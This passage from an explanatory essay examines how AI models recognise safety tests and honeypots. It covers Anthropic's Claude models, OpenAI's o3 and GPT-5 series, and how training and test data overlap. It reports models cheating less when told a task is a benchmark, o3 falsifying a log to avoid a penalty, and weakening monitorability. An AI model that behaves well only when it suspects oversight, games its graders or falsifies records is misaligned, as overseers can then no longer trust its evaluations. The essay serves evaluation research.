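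The method makes used tests easy to replace. If OpenAI trains on failures found in one month's conversations, it can test on the next month's conversations, which nobody selected for difficulty. But the conversations come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the company has to keep the sampled conversations out of training, or it will test the model on conversations it has already trained on.

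Random sampling also has the limits described earlier for fresh tests. At 1.7 cases per 100,000, a developer must sample about 60,000 replies to expect one case. The main experiments excluded business accounts, Codex, file attachments and API use. They also simulated only one reply at a time, so they would have missed a failure that develops over hours of independent work, as in the July incidents. Williams and colleagues report promising early results from simulating tools for agents. They also found that public collections of conversations gave weaker but still useful forecasts, so outside researchers could try the method without OpenAI's records.

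GPT-5-series models also treated the simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real traffic, and far less often than traditional evaluations.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. Anthropic faced this problem after training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes like its honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action in only two of about 52,000 prompts from the honeypot suite, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and safety. But the prompts were far from independent. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios, as Anthropic acknowledged in the card for its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic withheld the full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because that model, too, often said it was being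 tested.

Sonnet 4.5 objected to suspicious scenarios or said they might be tests in about 13% of conversations with Anthropic's automated auditor. Two outside organisations tested an early version. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models when AISI asked them directly to tell tests from real use. Its training may therefore have changed how often it mentioned tests more than how well it recognised them. Apollo Research found that the model was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and could not rule out that this partly explained its low rate of deception.

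Anthropic thought these remarks were related to safety training on behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, it confirmed that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts, but never Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, it instead used conversations about users' ethical dilemmas, the approach that did well in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, and removed other training material that it suspected of encouraging talk about tests.

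An early version of Opus 4.5 talked about tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose during training to a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic tentatively attributes the rise to having taught the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, since one possible motive is to test the model. If so, the independent revision partly recreated the side effect it was meant to avoid.

Opus 4.5's good behaviour seemed to depend less on recognising tests than Sonnet 4.5's did. Anthropic's researchers weakened internal activity associated with being tested in each model, then measured whether the model behaved worse. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately in Sonnet 4.5, but only slightly and in a few settings in Opus 4.5. Weakening unrelated internal activity sometimes had similar effects, so part of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the model. The researchers also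 changed their methods between the two models, so the comparison is only approximate.

The sequence does not isolate the effect of honeypot training either. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, an essay written on the day of the model's release, notes that it is unclear whether removing the honeypot prompts was the only change Anthropic made for this purpose. It also argues that developers who use synthetic honeypots as tests should not train on synthetic honeypots.

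Models can learn to mention being tested without training on alignment tasks. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that contained no such tasks. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Working out what a grader rewards helps with many tasks, so removing honeypots from the training data may slow this trend but probably won't stop it.

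Anthropic thinks another fault in Opus 4.5 was a side effect of an earlier repair, its measures against prompt injection. In two simulated cases, earlier versions of the model left out things they should have reported, including unfavourable search results about Anthropic's own safety work. A model that learns to distrust what it reads may also fail to pass on information that the user wants.

### Newer models and test recognition

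The problem has grown since then. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where recognising a test had shaped a choice the model made. It found this in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the system card figures discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). These figures aren't comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 13%, which counted only what the model wrote. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic says little about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

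OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports. If a model recognises nearly every test, developers can no longer compare how it behaves when it recognises a test with how it behaves when it doesn't.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that measured the effect on behaviour directly. The experiment gave models a honeypot task that they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

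| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of about five. Fable 5.2 also cheated very rarely on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on a public coding task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a honeypot. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to behave well specifically in honeypots, though the experiment cannot show how it learned to. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the added line might have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

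Monitoring has the same weakness if a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. This is a concern for repairs that rely partly on a monitor, such as OpenAI's for its long-running model.

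A model that reasons less about being tested hasn't necessarily learned to behave better. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. From the end of capability training to the released model, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

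### What companies disclose about overlap

To interpret a safety score, an outsider needs to know how closely the training data resembled the test. Companies differ widely in how much they disclose about this.

| Case | What the developer has disclosed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o after the rollback | Plans to train against sycophancy and to test for it, but not how it would keep the two apart |
| OpenAI's long-running model | That it built tests from the incidents, but not whether training used the same incidents |
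| GPT-5.6 | Which groups of attacks and tasks it trained on and which it held out |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | That training included prompts resembling the honeypots |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | That training included no such prompts, and what kind of data Anthropic used instead |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on ability tests | How many answers it rechecked for leaks or unintended solutions, with corrected scores |

The plan to train against sycophancy comes from OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The last row shows how precise companies can be. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it found 11 unintended solutions on a web-search benchmark, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

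Safety tests are harder to describe this precisely. A program can search the training data for a leaked answer, but two honeypots can have the same structure with no sentences in common. "Resembles" could mean that two scenes use the same fictional company with new names, or only that both offer a temptation. Developers could make this clearer by publishing a few matched pairs of training and test scenes, and by stating whether test scores influenced the choice of training data. Published scenes would no longer work as tests, so developers would have to choose ones they were ready to retire.
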